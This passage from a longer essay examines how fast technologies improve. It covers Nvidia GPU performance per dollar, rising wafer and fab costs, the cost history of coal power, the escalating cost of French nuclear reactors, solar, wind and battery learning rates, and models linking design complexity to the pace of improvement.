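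*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how far specialisation has gone since. In 2016 Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit numbers, which are too imprecise for much scientific work but good enough for AI. In 2017 it added units that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step. Together these changes raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. In the fastest GPU of each year, 16-bit performance grew 69 percent a year, while performance on the 64-bit numbers that scientists often need grew 41 percent. 64-bit performance peaked in 2022 and has since fallen, as Nvidia gave the chip space to other circuits.

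Faster clocks sped up almost every program, extra cores sped up only those that could be divided among them, and the latest gains are mostly in low-precision arithmetic. For sixty years, some measure of computing has improved at Moore's pace or faster, partly because people changed which measure they followed.

### Faster than exponential over a century

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, seem to contradict all this, since they found that progress had been accelerating. They used Koh and Magee's records of three functions: storing information, transmitting it and calculating with it. Each function had one series for performance and another for performance per dollar. Five of the six series reach back to the nineteenth century. The researchers kept only record-setting values and fitted a curve that can be slower or faster than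 an exponential:

performance = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here t is time, α and β set the level and the pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shortens steadily. At λ = −0.1, for instance, it would shrink by about eight months every decade. In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the exponential.

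The six data series do not establish which curve should replace a simple exponential. One candidate formula makes performance infinite at some future date, so it must fail before then. Kurzweil's double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, fitted nearly as well. Two ordinary exponentials joined at a break scored better than the first formula on five of the six series, but by too little to settle the matter. The joined exponentials imply that progress sped up once and then continued at a steady rate, while the other two curves imply that it was still accelerating.

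The result is compatible with the slowdowns in the table because it covers a different period. Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, when clock speed had only just stalled and five years before the Thai floods. Over such a long period, the slow early decades largely determine the shape of the curve. If a technology improves by 10 percent a year for fifty years, 40 percent for the next fifty and 15 percent for the last ten, a curve fitted to the whole record will still bend upwards, although progress has recently slowed by more than half. The measures also differ, since a supercomputer with thousands of processors can set a record for calculations per second even if none of its processors is faster than before.

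### AI chips per dollar

Recent records for AI chips show fast growth again. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit performance across all of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs grew 62 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 17 months. Launch prices rose 15 percent a year, so performance per dollar grew 41 percent a year, doubling every two years, the same pace as Moore's law. A tenfold jump like the one in 2016 and 2017 adds about 14 percent a year when spread over the 18 years, and Nvidia cannot repeat it in the same way. Estimates for a wider range of chips are lower. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman estimates that performance grew 36 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues think such studies give too much weight to chips that few people use, and wrongly count the block-multiplying units separately.

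The research group Epoch AI weighted each chip by how much buyers spent on it and found that performance per dollar, after inflation, rose by an average of 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Three years is a short record, but a longer comparison gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so it is 37 times better per dollar, which is also a gain of about 49 percent a year.

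All these figures use the peak speeds that manufacturers quote, but real programs often run well below them because they have to wait for data from memory. Memory has improved far more slowly. Per dollar of an Nvidia GPU, the amount of memory grew by only 9 percent a year, and the speed at which it can deliver data by 8 percent. These calculations use the price of the whole GPU, not the price of its memory chips. The fast memory that AI chips need is unlikely to get cheaper soon, because buyers have claimed nearly all of the supply into 2028, as the analyst Ben Bajarin (2026) reports in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*.

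Prices also include profit. Bajarin puts gross margins on GPUs in the mid-70s percent, so about three quarters of the price is above the direct cost of making them. Epoch AI values Google's own AI chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, and on that basis the TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. Competition could therefore make computing much cheaper for a while without any technical progress, and a shortage could keep prices high despite progress.

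### Transistors that no longer get cheaper

For most of the history of chips, computing got cheaper because transistors did. The National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) calculates that if four times as many devices fit on each square centimetre every three years, and processing a wafer (the silicon disc that chips are cut from) costs the same as before, the cost per device falls 37 percent a year. Flamm puts the actual fall at 20 to 30 percent a year while it lasted.

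Wafers have since become much more expensive. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* puts the price of a wafer at under 5,000 dollars ten years ago. Citing the newspaper China Times, it gives prices of 18,000 to 20,000 dollars for the 3-nanometre process and about 30,000 for the 2-nanometre process. If the price rises from 20,000 to 30,000 dollars, a wafer must yield 50 percent more working transistors to keep the cost per transistor the same.

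Milind Shah of Google found that cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometre process of 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it still fell by about 15 percent with the best version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process, but called this the weakest gain for a major process in over fifty years. Bajarin estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make with the 5-nanometre process and will cost about $11 with the coming 1.6-nanometre one. He is more confident of the direction than of the amounts, which come from his own model. All three estimates come from outsiders working without the manufacturers' accounts. They differ on when the fall ended, but agree that it has at least nearly stopped.

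Performance per dollar can still rise if designers get more out of each transistor. Nvidia's H100 came about three years after its A100. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), the H100 packed transistors only 50 percent more densely than the A100 and cost more per transistor. Yet in Epoch AI's data for early 2023, it offered about a quarter more performance per dollar.

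### Rock's law

Wafers cost more partly because the factories do. Rock's law is the observation that the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years. According to Conversable Economist (2025), Moore attributed it to Arthur Rock, a member of Intel's board. Others have put the doubling time at three years and called the pattern Moore's second law. An advanced factory now costs more than 10 billion dollars.

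Part of that increase could reflect bigger factories. But even for a fixed capacity of 50,000 wafers a month, Bajarin estimates that the cost rose from about 16 billion dollars for the 5-nanometre process to between 28 and 30 billion for the newest ones. Manufacturers could keep 60 to 70 percent of their equipment in the last major change of process, but the new transistor designs make much of it obsolete.

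Rock's law and Moore's law together describe the return on investment in chip factories. Suppose that a factory always processes the same number of wafers, that its cost doubles every four years, and that the number of transistors on each wafer doubles every two. Transistor output then quadruples each time factory cost doubles, so it grows with the square of factory cost (an elasticity of two). The factory cost per transistor halves every four years.

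The result depends on density growing faster than factory costs. If density took four years to double, as factory costs do, the elasticity would be one and transistors would stop getting cheaper. From the A100 to the H100, density grew fast enough to double in about five years. Kressel reports that industry sources expect only one doubling in the next ten years. If they are right and Rock's law continues, the factory cost per transistor will nearly triple over the decade.

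Few companies can keep paying for this. TSMC typically spends 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on factories and equipment. The consultancy Simon-Kucher counts a dozen manufacturers at the leading edge in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. Bajarin argues that leading-edge progress would have slowed drastically by now without AI companies, the first large group of customers willing to pay more for each transistor.

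## Electricity generation: slow, stalled and fast improvement in one industry

Electricity is a useful test of whether most technologies improve slowly, because every method of generating it makes the same product. A kilowatt-hour from a coal plant in 1902 did the same work as one from a solar panel does today, so researchers can compare costs over more than a century with little concern about changes in quality. Progress has also varied widely between methods. The cost of coal power fell by a factor of ten and then stopped falling, French reactors became more expensive as their builders gained experience, and solar power has improved faster than nearly every technology outside computing.

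### Steam turbines and the ceiling on efficiency

Most power stations of the twentieth century burned fuel to make steam that drove a turbine. Their thermal efficiency is the share of the fuel's energy that leaves the plant as electricity. Smil calculated in IEEE Spectrum that the efficiency of steam turbogenerators rose by about 1.5 percent a year over the century, or about 4.4-fold. The rate is 1.8 percent a year if the series ends with the combined-cycle plants of 2000, which burn gas in one turbine and use its hot exhaust to make steam for another.

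The efficiency of coal-fired power plants could never have followed Moore's law. In *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*, McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) traced American coal power from 1882 to 2006 and found that the first plants converted less than 3 percent of the coal's energy into electricity. If that share had doubled every two years, it would have passed 100 percent, which is impossible, in about a decade.

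The limit on a power plant's efficiency is well below 100 percent. A heat engine can convert at most a fraction 1 − T₁/T₂ of its heat into work, where T₂ is the temperature at which it takes in heat and T₁ is the temperature at which it releases it, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 538°C and cooling water at 27°C, the limit is 63 percent. Real plants take in much of their heat at lower temperatures, so McNerney and colleagues put the limit for typical modern designs at about 46 percent. Losses in the boiler, turbine, pumps and other equipment reduce efficiency to about 70 percent of that limit, or 32 percent overall. None of these losses exceeds 13 percent, so improving any one component gains little.

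Hotter steam would raise the theoretical limit on efficiency, but with sharply diminishing returns. Another 100 degrees would raise the limit from 63 to 67 percent, and the plant would need more expensive materials to withstand the heat.

The average efficiency of American coal plants grew about 3 percent a year for eighty years, reached 32 to 34 percent around 1960, and was still in that range in 2006. Travel speed also stalled around 1960. Physical limits were only part of the reason for the stall in efficiency, since European and Japanese averages kept rising. McNerney and colleagues suggest that American utilities had reached the point where fuel savings no longer justified a more expensive plant.

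### Why coal power stopped getting cheaper

McNerney and colleagues also split the cost of a kilowatt-hour into operation and maintenance, fuel, and capital, and calculated how much each contributed.

fuel cost = (coal price + transport) / (energy content × efficiency)

capital cost = (construction cost × repayment rate) / (capacity factor × 8,760)

Energy content is the energy in a given weight of coal, and construction cost is the cost per kilowatt of capacity. The repayment rate is the fraction of the building loan that the owner pays each year, including interest, over 30 years. The capacity factor is a plant's output in a year as a share of what it would produce at full power for all 8,760 hours.

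In 2006 money, a kilowatt-hour cost about 30 cents in 1902 and 3 cents in 1970, a fall of about 3.3 percent a year. By 2006 the cost had risen to nearly 5 cents. The table shows each factor's contribution in cents.

| Factor | 1902–1970 | 1970–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | −15.0 | +0.02 |
| Capacity factor | −7.0 | −0.1 |
| Construction cost | −3.4 | +1.5 |
| Operation and maintenance | −2.9 | +0.2 |
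| Transport of coal | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Price of coal at the mine | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Energy content of coal | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Interest rate | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Total | −27.2 | +1.8 |

About four fifths of the fall before 1970 came from efficiency and the capacity factor, neither of which can exceed 100 percent, so no industry can repeat such gains indefinitely. The capacity factor rose partly because demand changed. Early customers wanted electricity mainly for street lamps, which burned for a few hours a day, so expensive plants stood idle the rest of the time. Once people used electricity around the clock, the same equipment produced far more.

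Construction cost per kilowatt fell by a factor of 5.4 over the same period. Its share of the total looks small only because the other improvements had already reduced the capacity needed per kilowatt-hour. Part of the fall came from building bigger units. McNerney and colleagues use Joskow and Rose's estimate that cost per kilowatt is proportional to unit size to the power −0.183, so doubling the size saves about 12 percent. By that estimate, larger units alone would have cut the cost by about 40 percent between 1908 and 1970, compared with an actual fall of about 80 percent.

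Construction costs doubled between 1970 and 1987. They appear roughly level after that, although there are no figures for 1988 to 1999. New laws required plants to clean their exhaust gases. Joskow and Rose estimated that equipment to remove sulphur added about 15 percent to the cost of a plant and cooling towers another 6 percent. Units also became smaller, construction took longer and builders became less productive, but much of the increase remains unexplained.

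Part of the increase paid for cleaner air, a benefit that the cost of a kilowatt-hour does not measure. McNerney and colleagues compare this with the Model T Ford, whose price followed Wright's law closely until Ford replaced it with better and more expensive cars. A cost trend is likely to break when buyers or governments start to demand something the old product did not provide.

Unlike the cost of plants, the price of coal had no long-term trend. It moved up and down for 130 years, and statistical tests could not distinguish it from a random walk. McNerney and colleagues attribute this to trading. If people could predict that coal would be much more expensive in ten years, speculators would buy it now and store it, which would raise today's price and remove the predictable gain. If they could predict a steep fall, they would bet on it by selling borrowed coal. Traders cannot buy and store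 future knowledge of how to build a boiler, so technology can keep improving for a long time without trading cancelling out the improvements.

The division isn't clean, since miners have also improved their methods, and those gains may have offset the exhaustion of the best seams. Either way, the fuel did not get steadily cheaper, and its price sets a minimum cost for coal power. From 1984 onwards fuel and capital each made up a little under half of the total cost, so even if plants had cost nothing to build, output per dollar would not quite have doubled. Raising average efficiency from 33 to 43 percent would have cut the fuel bill by only 23 percent. The minimum also changes with the price of coal, which alone raised the cost of generation by 64 percent between 1968 and 1978, largely because of the oil embargo and an expected miners' strike.

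Output per dollar rose tenfold between 1902 and 1970, while coal went from powering street lights to supplying about half of a vastly larger electricity system. Cumulative generation must have grown far more than tenfold, so output per dollar rose less than proportionally. From 1970 to 2006, output per dollar fell even as the industry kept generating more electricity.

Gas plants have recently become more expensive too, but for another reason. A shortage of turbines, partly due to demand from data centres, roughly doubled the cost of building a combined-cycle plant in the United States, to about 2,400 dollars per kilowatt, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026). Because the increase comes from a shortage rather than lost expertise, at least part of it could disappear once turbine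 makers expand their factories.

### Reactors that cost more with experience

Conditions in France were unusually good for making nuclear power cheaper. From the early 1970s, the country built 58 pressurised water reactors, most of them in large series of nearly identical units. One state-owned utility ordered them all, the rules were stable, and by 2000 the reactors produced nearly 80 percent of the country's electricity. If experience alone made reactors cheaper, their cost should have fallen in France.

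Grubler (2009), in *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, found the opposite. He had only the programme's total construction spending for each year, not the costs of individual reactors. He therefore spread each reactor's cost over its building period, assuming that spending rose to a peak and then fell, and divided each year's total by the capacity under construction. He repeated the calculation in 24 versions to see how far the result depended on such assumptions.

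| Period | Construction cost per kilowatt, in 1998 francs |
|---|---|
| 1974 | 4,200 |
| 1984 | 7,000 |
| 1990 | 10,000 |
| Last four reactors, 1990s | 14,500 |

Adjusted for inflation, the last French reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the early ones, and at least three times as much in every version. Average building time doubled from 63 months for the first series to 126 for the last. Grubler called this "a case of negative learning by doing" in the subtitle of the journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010).

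If the first six reactors are the starting point, cumulative capacity doubled about three and a half times by the end of the programme, and the cost per unit of capacity rose about 40 percent with each doubling. The elasticity of capacity per franc with respect to cumulative capacity was therefore roughly −0.5, so returns were negative. An earlier starting point would give a less extreme figure. The cost of running the reactors stayed about the same.

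Grubler mainly blames repeated design changes. The utility wanted bigger reactors because it expected them to be cheaper per kilowatt, but they were harder to build. Manufacturers wanted more French components, and the state's atomic energy commission wanted a design free of American licences. Builders of the last series, which was entirely French, could use little of what had been learned from the earlier ones. Overcapacity also contributed, because the utility slowed construction to keep its workforce together after demand fell short of forecasts. Grubler thinks improved safety explains little of the increase.

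Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, used reactor costs that the French national auditor had published in 2012 and concluded that earlier work had overestimated how much costs had risen. They also found that costs fell as builders gained experience with a single reactor model. This supports Grubler's explanation more than his phrase, since builders did learn when the design stayed the same.

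Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, argued that researchers had generalised from too few countries. (This is Ted Nordhaus, not the economist behind the cost formula that forecast poorly.) They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, more than half of those ever built. Costs had risen sharply in the United States but much less in several other countries, and in South Korea they had fallen over several decades. They concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* makes the same case, arguing that people in hardly any other field get worse at something by doing more of it. Nordhaus co-founded the institute, which advocates nuclear power.

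Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the comparison was selective and included early demonstration reactors, which are poor guides to commercial costs. Other critics objected to Lovering and colleagues' use of overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in a single night, without interest. This measure makes countries easier to compare but leaves out much of what delays add to the cost. Critics also wanted independent confirmation of South Korea's figures, which came from its own industry.

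The South Korean case, if the figures are right, shows that rising costs are avoidable, though not that they are rare. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) helps explain the American increase. It found that later American plants of a given design had cost more than the first. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

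France's next reactor, at Flamanville, continued the pattern. Construction began in 2007, and the plant first supplied the grid in December 2024. By then the operator's estimate of the cost had risen from 3.3 billion to more than 13 billion euros, excluding interest. That is about 8,000 euros per kilowatt, compared with the 3,000 that Grubler had suggested in 2009 as a cautious lower bound for the new design. A single reactor built after a long pause is weak evidence of what a steady series would cost, but there is no sign here that the trend has reversed.

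### Solar power, wind and batteries

Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are mass-produced and burn no fuel. Dardour and colleagues give the costs of these technologies and of the older renewable sources up to 2025. Most of the figures are levelised costs, the average cost of a kilowatt-hour over a plant's life, including construction, operation and financing. The last column converts the total change into an average yearly rate.

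| Technology | Cost in 2025 | Change since 2010 | Average yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large batteries | $140 per kWh of storage capacity | −95% | −18% |
| Solar panels | 4.4 cents per kWh | −89% | −14% |
| Solar heat from mirrors | 11.5 cents | −72% | −8% |
| Onshore wind | 3.3 cents | −71% | −8% |
| Offshore wind | 7.8 cents | −63% | −6% |
| Bioenergy | 8.6 cents | −3% | −0.2% |
| Hydropower | 6.2 cents | +41% | +2% |
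| Geothermal | 8.9 cents | +53% | +3% |

Solar output per dollar doubled about every five years, and battery capacity per dollar about every three and a half. Both improved more slowly than Moore's law but much faster than the 1.5 to 3 percent a year that Smil considers usual. Output per dollar fell for hydropower and geothermal power, which depend heavily on the site of each plant.

In solar and wind power, as in most technologies in the cost records, capacity per dollar has grown less than proportionally with cumulative capacity. Dardour and colleagues estimate a learning rate of 34 percent for the installed cost of solar plants and 25 percent for onshore wind, which correspond to elasticities of capacity per dollar of about 0.60 and 0.42. Measured against buyers' cumulative spending instead, the elasticities are about 1.5 for solar and 0.7 for wind. Each extra dollar spent on solar plants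 has therefore gone with a larger improvement than the one before, while the returns in wind have diminished.

The solar result depends on the period measured. Our World in Data's learning rate of 20 percent for panels, which comes from a longer record, implies an elasticity of only about 0.5 with respect to spending. The recent rate is higher partly because panel prices fell by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024. Dardour and colleagues attribute that fall mainly to Chinese manufacturers, who had built so many factories that they were selling at close to the cost of production, which left little room to lower prices further by cutting profits.

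Learning rates for single regions are even harder to interpret. The estimated rate for solar power is 49 percent in Europe, 22 percent in China and 15 percent in Brazil. The gap between Europe and Brazil probably comes from how much solar power each had in 2010, not from European installers learning three times as fast. Europe already had a lot, so its capacity has doubled only a few times since, while Brazil started from almost nothing. Both bought panels that had become cheaper largely because of production elsewhere, and a similar fall in cost spread over fewer doublings gives a higher learning rate.

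Wind equipment became cheaper and produced more electricity. Between 2010 and 2025 the installed cost of onshore wind fell 59 percent, from 2,381 to 976 dollars per kilowatt. Larger rotors and taller towers helped raise the average capacity factor from 27 to 36 percent, so each kilowatt of capacity produced a third more electricity. Worldwide capacity grew 6.7-fold while electricity per dollar rose about 3.5-fold, an elasticity of roughly 0.65. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, wind turbines improved much more slowly, with a learning rate of just 5 percent, but that series ended earlier and covered the price of turbines rather than the cost of electricity.

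China weighs heavily in all the worldwide averages. It built three quarters of the world's new onshore wind capacity in 2025, at unusually low cost. Without China, the average cost would have been 5.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for wind instead of 3.3, and 5.5 cents for solar power instead of 4.4. Some of the worldwide decline therefore reflects construction moving to China, where it is cheaper, and costs have fallen less for buyers elsewhere.

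Battery costs fell by nearly 30 percent in 2025, and in China a large battery now costs less than 70 dollars per kilowatt-hour. A 2015 Council on Foreign Relations essay, *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies*, reported that the experience curves of batteries and solar panels had similar slopes. If that still holds, battery capacity per dollar also grows more slowly than cumulative production.

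Cheaper batteries matter because a kilowatt-hour at noon is not a perfect substitute for one at midnight, a difference that levelised cost does not measure. Dardour and colleagues put the cost of solar power at sunny sites, with enough storage to meet demand 95 percent of the time, at 5.4 to 8.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from more than 10 cents in 2020. Electricity from new gas plants costs about 5.3 cents in the United States, where gas is cheap, and close to 10 cents in Japan, Germany and Italy. With storage included, solar power is cheaper than new gas in some places and more expensive in others.

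These technologies also need raw materials, so their costs may have a floor too. Rising silicon prices made solar cells more expensive in 2005 and 2006, and battery metals became more expensive again in early 2026. But this floor is lower than coal power's and easier to reduce. Most of the cost of solar-grade silicon comes from processing, which can improve. Battery makers can also change materials much more easily than a coal plant can change fuels. They have already replaced most nickel and cobalt with iron and phosphate, and sodium becomes more attractive as lithium prices rise.

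Dardour and colleagues expect progress to slow. They project that the installed cost of solar plants will fall from 667 dollars per kilowatt in 2025 to 351 in 2035, a decline of about 6 percent a year, which is half the earlier pace. For onshore wind they project a decline of about 2 percent a year, which is within Smil's range.

Wright's law predicts such a slowdown even if learning continues at the same rate. The world had 2,392 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025, having added 511 that year. At that pace, the total would reach about 7,500 gigawatts in 2035, which is 1.65 doublings. With a learning rate of 34 percent, the cost would then fall to about 336 dollars, close to the projection. Costs could fall faster if annual construction keeps growing, but the projection also assumes no major trade conflicts or changes in industrial policy.

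### Panels, prices and complete systems

The Council on Foreign Relations essay compares computer chips with silicon solar panels, which are about the same age. Over roughly fifty years, the computing power of a chip of a given size rose more than a billionfold, while the power of a solar panel of a given size about doubled. Commercial panels had reached an efficiency of around 15 percent, twice that of the first panel that Sharp sold in 1963. Doubling in fifty years means improving by 1.4 percent a year, slightly more slowly than steam turbines did.

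Like turbines, solar panels have a limit on their efficiency, because they cannot produce more energy than they receive from sunlight. Laboratory cells of other types had already passed 40 percent efficiency, so commercial panels were well below what is physically possible. But even a panel that converted all the sunlight it received would have been less than seven times as efficient as the ones on sale. Unlike transistors, solar cells do not improve as they get smaller.

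Panel prices had no such ceiling. The essay attributes their fall to cheaper materials, automated factories and less waste, all of which came with large-scale production. In Lafond and colleagues' data, prices fell by 11 percent a year. Solar panels have thus improved slowly in efficiency, the measure engineers might choose, but quickly in price, which buyers care about.

The cost of a complete system is a third measure. In 2015, a complete rooftop system in the United States cost more than four times as much as its panels, so free panels would have reduced the bill by less than a quarter. The essay concluded that cheaper panels would do little to reduce the final cost and that no revolution in energy would follow. That prediction was too pessimistic, at least for large solar farms, whose installed cost fell 88 percent between 2010 and 2025. Costs could fall that far only because frames,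 wiring, electronics and labour also became much cheaper. In 2025, renewable sources together overtook coal as the world's largest source of generating capacity.

The essay's point about installation still applies in countries where labour and permits are expensive. A large solar plant cost 1,180 dollars per kilowatt in the United States in 2025 and about 533 in China. Electricity from new plants cost 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in the United States and 6.5 in Germany, nearly twice as much as in China. Dardour and colleagues blame slow permits, long waits for grid connections, and the cost of everything other than the panels. These can outweigh technical progress. According to PV Tech's report on IRENA's figures for 2024, the American cost rose from 5.9 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in one year.

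Interest matters just as much, because the owner of a solar plant pays nearly all of its cost before it produces anything. A plant financed over 30 years costs twice as much per year at 10 percent interest as at 3 percent, according to the repayment formula that McNerney and colleagues used for coal plants. Real financing costs range from about 3 percent in the United States to more than 10 percent in the riskiest economies. In 2025 the installed cost of solar plants fell by about 6 percent worldwide, but their electricity got no cheaper, because financing became more expensive and output fell slightly.

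For solar power, the relation between investment and progress depends on how progress is measured. Panel efficiency only doubled over decades of rapidly growing production, so its growth was extremely sublinear in cumulative production. Panel prices responded much more strongly, though still sublinearly. The cost of electricity in a particular country may not respond at all in a given year.

### How the 2013 solar forecast turned out

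In 2013, Nagy and colleagues used the generalised Moore's law to forecast the cost of solar electricity from data for 1977 to 2009. They expected household systems to produce electricity for 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, not counting storage. They gave a range of 3 to 12 cents for 2020 and 0.4 to 11 cents for 2030, based on the typical size of past errors. Coal power cost about 5 cents at the plant when they made the forecast, and they did not expect it to get cheaper.

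Nagy and colleagues also noted that electricity from large solar plants typically cost about two thirds as much as electricity from household systems. Their forecast for large plants in 2020 therefore works out to 4 cents, with a range of 2 to 8. The worldwide average that year was about 7 cents in 2025 dollars, or roughly 5 cents in early-2010s dollars. The forecast was too low by about a fifth, a small error for a technology whose costs had been changing by more than 10 percent a year. Solar prices had risen shortly before the forecast was made, and Nagy and colleagues were right to treat the rise as temporary.

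The forecast was about household systems, and for those it did much worse in the United States. The investment bank Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy Analysis* of 2020 put the unsubsidised cost of electricity from American rooftops at 15 to 23 cents. Even after adjusting for inflation, most or all of that is above the top of the forecast range. Large plants had become several times cheaper than rooftops, instead of a third cheaper, because much of the cost of a rooftop system goes on selling, permitting and installing it one house at a time. The trend in the technology continued roughly as expected, but the technology made up a shrinking share of the cost of these systems.

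The forecast for 2030, about 1.3 cents for large plants, also looks too optimistic. Dardour and colleagues expect installed costs to fall by 39 percent between 2025 and 2030. If the cost of electricity falls by the same percentage, it will be about 2.7 cents in 2025 dollars, or a little under 2 cents in early-2010s dollars. That would still be well within the forecast's range for large plants, but the range is so wide, from 0.3 to 7 cents, that few plausible outcomes lie outside it.

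## Models of why some technologies improve faster

Solar panels got cheaper quickly, while French reactors got more expensive. To explain such differences, researchers have tried to derive a technology's speed of improvement from its design, looking at how strongly its parts depend on one another and how its performance changes with size.

### Trial and error on connected parts

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, treat a technology as a set of components, each with its own cost. A component can be a physical part or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. Changing one component also changes the costs of those that depend on it. In the model, each attempt at improvement has four steps:

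1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components whose costs depend on it, including itself.
3. Draw a new cost at random for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than the old total. Otherwise, go back to the old ones.

Suppose first that a component affects only itself, and that each attempt to improve it is equally likely to produce any cost between 0 and 1. If its cost is now 0.5, half of all attempts succeed, and a success lowers the cost to 0.25 on average. At 0.25, only one attempt in four succeeds. Each success halves the cost on average, but takes twice as many attempts as the one before. After t attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + t), so halving the cost requires roughly doubling the total number of attempts.

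If a component affects three components, counting itself, all three new costs have to be low together. Halving the old total then cuts the chance of success to an eighth instead of a half. In general, after many attempts,

cost = constant × attempts^(−1/(γd*))

Here γ is the difficulty of improving a single component. The chance that a random draw beats a given low cost is proportional to that cost raised to the power γ, so halving the cost halves the chance if γ is 1 and quarters it if γ is 2. If every component affects the same number of components, counting itself, the design complexity, d*, is that number. McNerney and colleagues describe the exponent in the same terms in the journal version, published in 2011. The table shows what the exponent implies when γ is 1.

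| Design complexity d* | Growth in total attempts needed to halve cost | Fall in cost when total attempts double | Elasticity of output per dollar with respect to attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 4-fold | 29% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8-fold | 21% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 64-fold | 11% | 0.17 |

Output per dollar grows linearly with the number of attempts when d* is 1, and slower than linearly when d* is higher. It could grow faster than linearly only if γ were below one, which would mean that very cheap versions of a component were unusually common. The number of components does not affect the exponent, although a design with more of them takes longer to start improving. A chip with billions of transistors can therefore improve quickly, provided that changing one part rarely affects the others.

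These results agree with the cost records in one respect, since most of the technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied have elasticities below one with respect to cumulative production. McNerney and colleagues note that when γd* is 3, costs fall by about 20 percent per doubling, a common learning rate. This match is weak support for the model, because γ is hard to measure independently and a suitable value of it can reproduce almost any learning rate.

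Attempts are also hard to count, so researchers have to test the model with a stand-in such as cumulative production or research spending. If each attempt costs more than the last, as it may in chipmaking, returns on spending diminish faster than returns on attempts.

The model leaves out much of what engineers do. Engineers use science and past experience to decide what to try, while the model draws new costs at random. They can also redesign a product so that its parts depend less on one another, but the model keeps the dependencies fixed. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications. Component costs in the model can also fall towards zero, so nothing in it corresponds to the price of coal, which set a minimum cost for coal power. Nor does the model explain why anyone pays for attempts at improvement.

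### Bottlenecks

In real designs, some components affect many others and some affect few. A component's cost can fall when designers change that component or another that affects it. In the long run, how fast its cost falls depends on the smallest number of components that any one of these changes affects. The design complexity of the whole technology is this number for the slowest-improving component, because the others eventually become so cheap that this one dominates the total cost.

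McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components, running each design 50,000 times. In one design, four components tied for slowest to improve, and the total cost fell fairly steadily. In another, a single component was much harder to improve than the rest. Both its cost and the total cost stayed the same for long stretches, then dropped sharply when an attempt to improve it succeeded.

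Bottlenecks limit improvement even without trial and error. If a part accounts for 15 percent of a product's cost and becomes free, the total falls by only 15 percent. If instead that part never gets cheaper while the cost of everything else halves every two years, the total can never fall below 15 percent of its original level.

| Year | Cost of the improving parts | Cost of the part that never improves | Total cost | Share of the part that never improves |
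|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 15 | 100 | 15% |
| 4 | 21.3 | 15 | 36.3 | 41% |
| 8 | 5.3 | 15 | 20.3 | 74% |
| 12 | 1.3 | 15 | 16.3 | 92% |

The total cost falls by 64 percent in the first four years but by only 20 percent in the last four, although most of the parts improve as fast as before. Output per dollar can never exceed 6.7 times its starting level. American rooftop solar systems had this problem when panels became cheap but installation did not. But by year 12, halving the cost of the neglected part would nearly halve the total, so companies have far more reason to work on it than at the start.

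### A shared stock of ideas

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, try to explain why performance so often grows exponentially with time and why the rate differs so much between fields. They assume that all inventors draw on a shared stock of ideas about how to make things work. One such idea, trapping light inside a glass fibre, is useful in telecommunications, microscopy and fingerprinting.

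New ideas come from combining old ones. In the basic simulation, each idea takes part in one attempted combination a year on average, and a quarter of the attempts succeed. A stock of 100 ideas makes 50 pairs, of which 12 or 13 produce something new, so the stock grows by 12.5 percent a year. Each technology then converts this growth into its own improvement rate:

K_J = ±A_J · (1/d_J) · K

K is the growth rate of the stock of ideas and K_J is the improvement rate of technology J, both expressed as continuous rates. d_J is the number of components that a typical component affects, as in the model of McNerney and colleagues. A technology with a higher d_J can absorb fewer of the new ideas. A_J is the percentage change in performance that goes with a one percent change in the size of the key part. It is negative for technologies that improve by shrinking, and the sign in front is chosen to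 make the rate positive.

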